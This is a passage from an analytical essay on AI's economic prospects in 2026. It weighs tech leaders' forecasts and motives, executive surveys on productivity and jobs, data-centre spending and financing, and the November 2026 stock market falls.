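Other leaders have been less alarmed. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that useful products lag behind impressive demonstrations. Meta still planned capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, and in October he told investors that Muse, its AI agent, would be "highly profitable over multiple years", according to the Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

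Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the BBC in 2025 that companies had clearly invested too much in the internet, yet nobody would now question its importance. He expected AI to follow the same course. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote to Congress in December 2026 that America "must win the global AI competition". Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison as Pichai, while Huang's language is closer to the White House's.

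Musk's statements are the hardest to reconcile with one another. In October, a month after he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, he suggested that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could reach annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was less than $20 billion, so even the lower figure would be more than a 25-fold increase. The two positions are compatible if he thinks slowing the most advanced models would hardly affect sales, but his forecast would also require customers to adopt AI far faster than the Census data suggest.

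Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His claim is about one method, and his company is working on another, AI that learns how the physical world behaves, so his dissent gives little support to the view that AI will remain a normal technology. If he is right, though, the leading companies are spending heavily on the wrong approach, and predicted dates for human-level AI that are based on their recent progress are too early.

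### Who gains from which forecast

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of hype and of regulatory capture, or persuading the government to write rules that protect established companies from competition. Warnings about AI can also advertise it, because a product powerful enough to threaten civilisation sounds worth buying. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if somebody else were in charge of OpenAI.

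Shared limits could also save the leading companies money. Rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly would normally risk breaking competition law, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, reports that investors moved billions of dollars from chipmakers to software companies on the first morning of trading after Amodei's September essay. They may have reasoned that slower AI development would help the companies that buy chips and hurt Nvidia, which sells them. One morning's share prices are weak evidence, but they show that a call for caution can be good for some AI companies' shares.

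The details of Amodei's proposal fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. A company looking for protection would want one mild national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting states instead to be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have complied with the rules. Large companies could still pay for audits more easily than small ones. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what Altman and Brockman call "a real competitive cost", although they give no figure.

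Reassurance about AI can be just as profitable. Huang sells the chips, and Zuckerberg has to justify Meta's spending to its shareholders. LeCun has something to gain if investors lose confidence in language models. Since nearly every position suits somebody's business, a leader's motives are a poor guide to whether he is right. Remarks that could cost the speaker money deserve more weight. Zuckerberg's remark about slow agents is one example, because Meta sells an agent. Another comes from Amodei, who runs a large technology company and has said that nobody should trust such companies to regulate themselves completely.

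Employees who warn about AI are harder to accuse of marketing, because many of them own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. AI company employees published a letter in July 2026, and Common Dreams reported at the end of November that people in the industry were warning that the newest models might already be becoming too powerful to control. Because employees choose whether to sign, a letter can show that some people with inside knowledge hold a view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

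### What the buyers report

The best evidence on executives who buy AI comes from surveys that Yotzov and colleagues ran between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four national surveys (in the American case, a regional branch does), and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. American and British executives take part unpaid, after staff confirm their identities by telephone. The researchers chose this method because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors, in some cases as many as 80% of respondents.

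Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI affected their own firms. The executives reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the past three years and almost no effect on jobs. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%, which would amount to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028.

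| | Past effect on jobs | Expected effect on productivity | Expected effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.09% | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Britain | −0.14% | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Germany | +0.07% | +0.9% | Smaller fall |
| Australia | +0.32% | +0.9% | Gains and losses about equally common |

The 1.4% gain that executives expect over three years is a little under 0.5% a year. Yotzov and colleagues cite one lower forecast and one higher. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66% to American productivity over a decade, while Briggs and Kodnani think generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points every year. The two forecasts use different measures of productivity, so the comparison is rough. After years of weak growth, most countries would welcome the gain the executives expect, but it is far smaller than the transformation that Amodei describes.

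Executives disagreed more than these averages suggest. About six in ten expected AI to have no effect on productivity, and about as many expected no effect on jobs. Another 8% expected AI to cut their workforce by more than 5%, the most extreme answer available, and the researchers counted each of these answers as a cut of 7.5%. A firm that planned to lose half its staff counted the same as one that planned to lose 6%. If all of that 8% had expected to lose half their staff, the average expected cut would have been about 4% instead of 0.7%. The survey is good evidence that most executives don't expect a transformation by 2028, but it can't show how much change the executives with the most extreme forecasts expect.

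Executives in these surveys have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they have had little practice at predicting the effects of AI, and they expect those effects to be nearly five times as large over the next three years as over the last three. They may be seeing early results that don't yet show in their firms' accounts, or repeating what they have read.

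American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. This conflicts with the executives' forecast, perhaps because employees who already have jobs see no threat in reduced hiring. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which matches the payroll data on young workers.

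Consultancies publish newer figures, but they also sell advice on AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Consultancies have an interest in making AI look widespread, because companies don't want to be the last to adopt it. The flat earnings figure may not hurt McKinsey's business either, because a company that has bought AI and seen no return is a likely client.

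PwC, which also advises companies on AI, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries for its *29th Global CEO Survey* (January 2026). It found that 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both. That leaves 44% reporting some benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 37% reported an effect on earnings, but in the central-bank surveys only about 11% of firms reported any effect on productivity. The questions differ, and a small saving can improve earnings without visibly changing sales per employee. Sampling may also matter, because a consultancy is likely to hear from larger companies. In all three cases, most executives have so far seen no financial return.

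### How executives' answers have changed

The British survey asked its questions twice, so it can show whether executives changed their minds.

| British executives | February–April 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 61% | 71% |
| Executives who don't use AI at work | 45% | 25% |
| Executives' average use per week | 0.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Expected effect on productivity over three years | +1.5% | +1.9% |
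| Expected effect on employment over three years | −0.8% | −1.4% |

Over about nine months, the expected loss of jobs nearly doubled, while the expected gain in productivity rose by only about a quarter. Productivity here means sales per employee, so adding the last two rows gives a rough figure for expected output, which fell slightly, from about 0.7% to 0.5%. British executives had become more convinced that AI would let them employ fewer people, but not that it would help them sell more. The size of these changes would not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. The direction fits their view less well, since they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other work. Some may well do so at other firms or new ones, which the survey doesn't cover.

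McKinsey's repeated survey question shows a similar pattern up to the summer of 2026. Companies were using more AI, but the share reporting that it had affected earnings had not grown. Yotzov and colleagues plan to run all four national surveys twice a year, which should eventually show whether the expected gains arrive. British executives made their first set of predictions in early 2025, and these can be checked in early 2028.

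Much of the evidence about AI buyers in the autumn of 2026 comes from the companies that sell to them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, told analysts on 2 December that he saw "incredible acceleration" in customers' adoption and use of its AI products. He was well placed to know how much customers used the products, but had less insight into whether the products helped them.

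### What the spending reveals

The companies building AI are spending far more than the modest expectations of the companies buying it would suggest. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of the money goes on data centres and the chips inside them. Many people take such sums as proof that the companies expect AI to be transformative, because they consider spending stronger evidence than public statements.

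A company that doesn't expect AI to transform its market might still spend as much on it as one that does. Suppose a company could build data centres for $100 billion, and would lose a business worth $1 trillion to rivals if AI transformed its market and it had no data centres. It should then build them if it thinks the chance of a transformation is above 10%. A board that puts the chance at only 15% would spend as much as a board that is certain. If the data centres would be useful anyway, for storing photographs or showing advertisements, the threshold is lower.

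Ordinary customer demand is another sufficient reason to invest in AI. A company that can rent out every chip it installs has reason to order more, whether or not its leaders expect superintelligence. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said that demand for its AI equipment was outpacing supply and forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. The memory chipmaker Micron had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue shows that much of this demand is real, even if the customers' own gains are harder to find.

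Spending is also weaker evidence of a company's beliefs when somebody else provides the money, because it then depends on what lenders believe too. In November 2025 Huang told investors that the hundreds of billions of dollars still to be invested in AI would be "fully cash flow funded" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *AI bubble fears return as markets question huge investments*, 2025). A year later, the European Central Bank found that free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and investment, had turned negative in 2026 for most of the largest American cloud providers. It also cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms' capital spending could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, adds that the cloud providers were covering the shortfall with debt, some of it off their balance sheets.

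Some of the money spent on AI returns to the company that supplied it. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had also committed to buying $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips to supply it. Fakti.bg reports an estimate that AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in 2027. An order that the seller has helped to pay for is poor evidence of how much the buyer would have spent otherwise. Financing customers isn't necessarily foolish, though, and carmakers have lent money to car buyers for a century.

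### How leaders explained the falls of November 2026

In November 2026 investors began to doubt that all this spending would pay off. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, had reached a record on 6 October. It fell by 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, its worst week since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The listing raised $91 billion, and the shares gained 17% on their first day and lost more than 8% on their second. By then the seven largest technology stocks had lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks, according to an Agence France-Presse count in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Chipmakers' shares fell furthest. At its lowest point on 25 November, an index of them was more than 43% below its June record, Chauhan reported for Reuters in *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited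 by afternoon bounce*.

Several things had gone wrong at once. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in September, just as AI companies needed to borrow more. The Democrats' election victories made tighter rules and fewer data centres more likely. Then Huang resigned from Nvidia, before the board reinstated him on 23 November.

AI's leaders didn't accept that any of this showed a problem with AI. On 16 November, before the worst of the falls, Altman told a conference that revenue and demand were growing so strongly that "the industry will be fine", as Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia* reports. He wasn't worried about funding either, because investors had wanted far more shares in AI companies over the past year than were on offer, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Altman zeigt sich gelassen trotz OpenAI-Konkurrenz durch Semafor-Event*.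 The leaders of Nvidia and the server maker Dell also dismissed talk of a bubble and pointed to their sales.

At the same event, Altman gave a warning that was more useful than his reassurance: many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, as Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*. If three chipmakers each expect to win the same $50 billion order from OpenAI, they are together counting on $150 billion of sales, and two of them will lose the order however well AI does. He added that nobody can build data centres without limit. Altman was more candid, or at least more practised, than he had been a year earlier, when he bristled at a friendly investor's question about how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of commitments and soon afterwards had to walk back his finance chief's suggestion that the government should "backstop" AI investment, as Semafor's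 *View* recounts.

Investors wanted to know whether sales would eventually cover the cost of the chips, the electricity and the interest on the debt. Most of the leaders replied with figures for growth. Strong demand is only part of the answer, because a company that sells computing power for less than it costs to provide will have no trouble finding customers.

The falls in share prices are weak evidence about AI itself, because prices can drop without anybody changing their mind about the technology. Investors discount future profits by the return they could get elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today, and at 6% about $56. A rise of one percentage point removes about 9% of the value, even if the profit is just as certain as before. The loss is largest for companies whose profits lie furthest in the future, which include much of the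 AI industry.

Croucher sees the falls as a judgment on how companies finance AI, and thinks the discipline would be good for the industry. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *AI Bubble Update*, mostly agrees. He sees a historically wide gap between what AI companies are spending and the revenue they can expect, but notes that investors also overbuilt railways, electricity and the internet, all of which transformed the economy. Chipmakers and companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them out have suffered most so far, while large firms with other sources of income have held up better. This is roughly what Pichai had predicted. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it isn't evidence against Kokotajlo's, because investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that is about to become dangerous.

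Financing costs could still affect how soon that happens. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, and on 25 November shares in SoftBank, one of its main investors, fell 14% on fears that it would struggle to raise more money. If lenders become cautious, AI companies may have to train fewer large models, which would slow the self-improvement loop without any treaty or law. Amodei has asked for a slowdown in which companies spend the extra time on safety research, but a company that is short of cash may decide it can't afford to.
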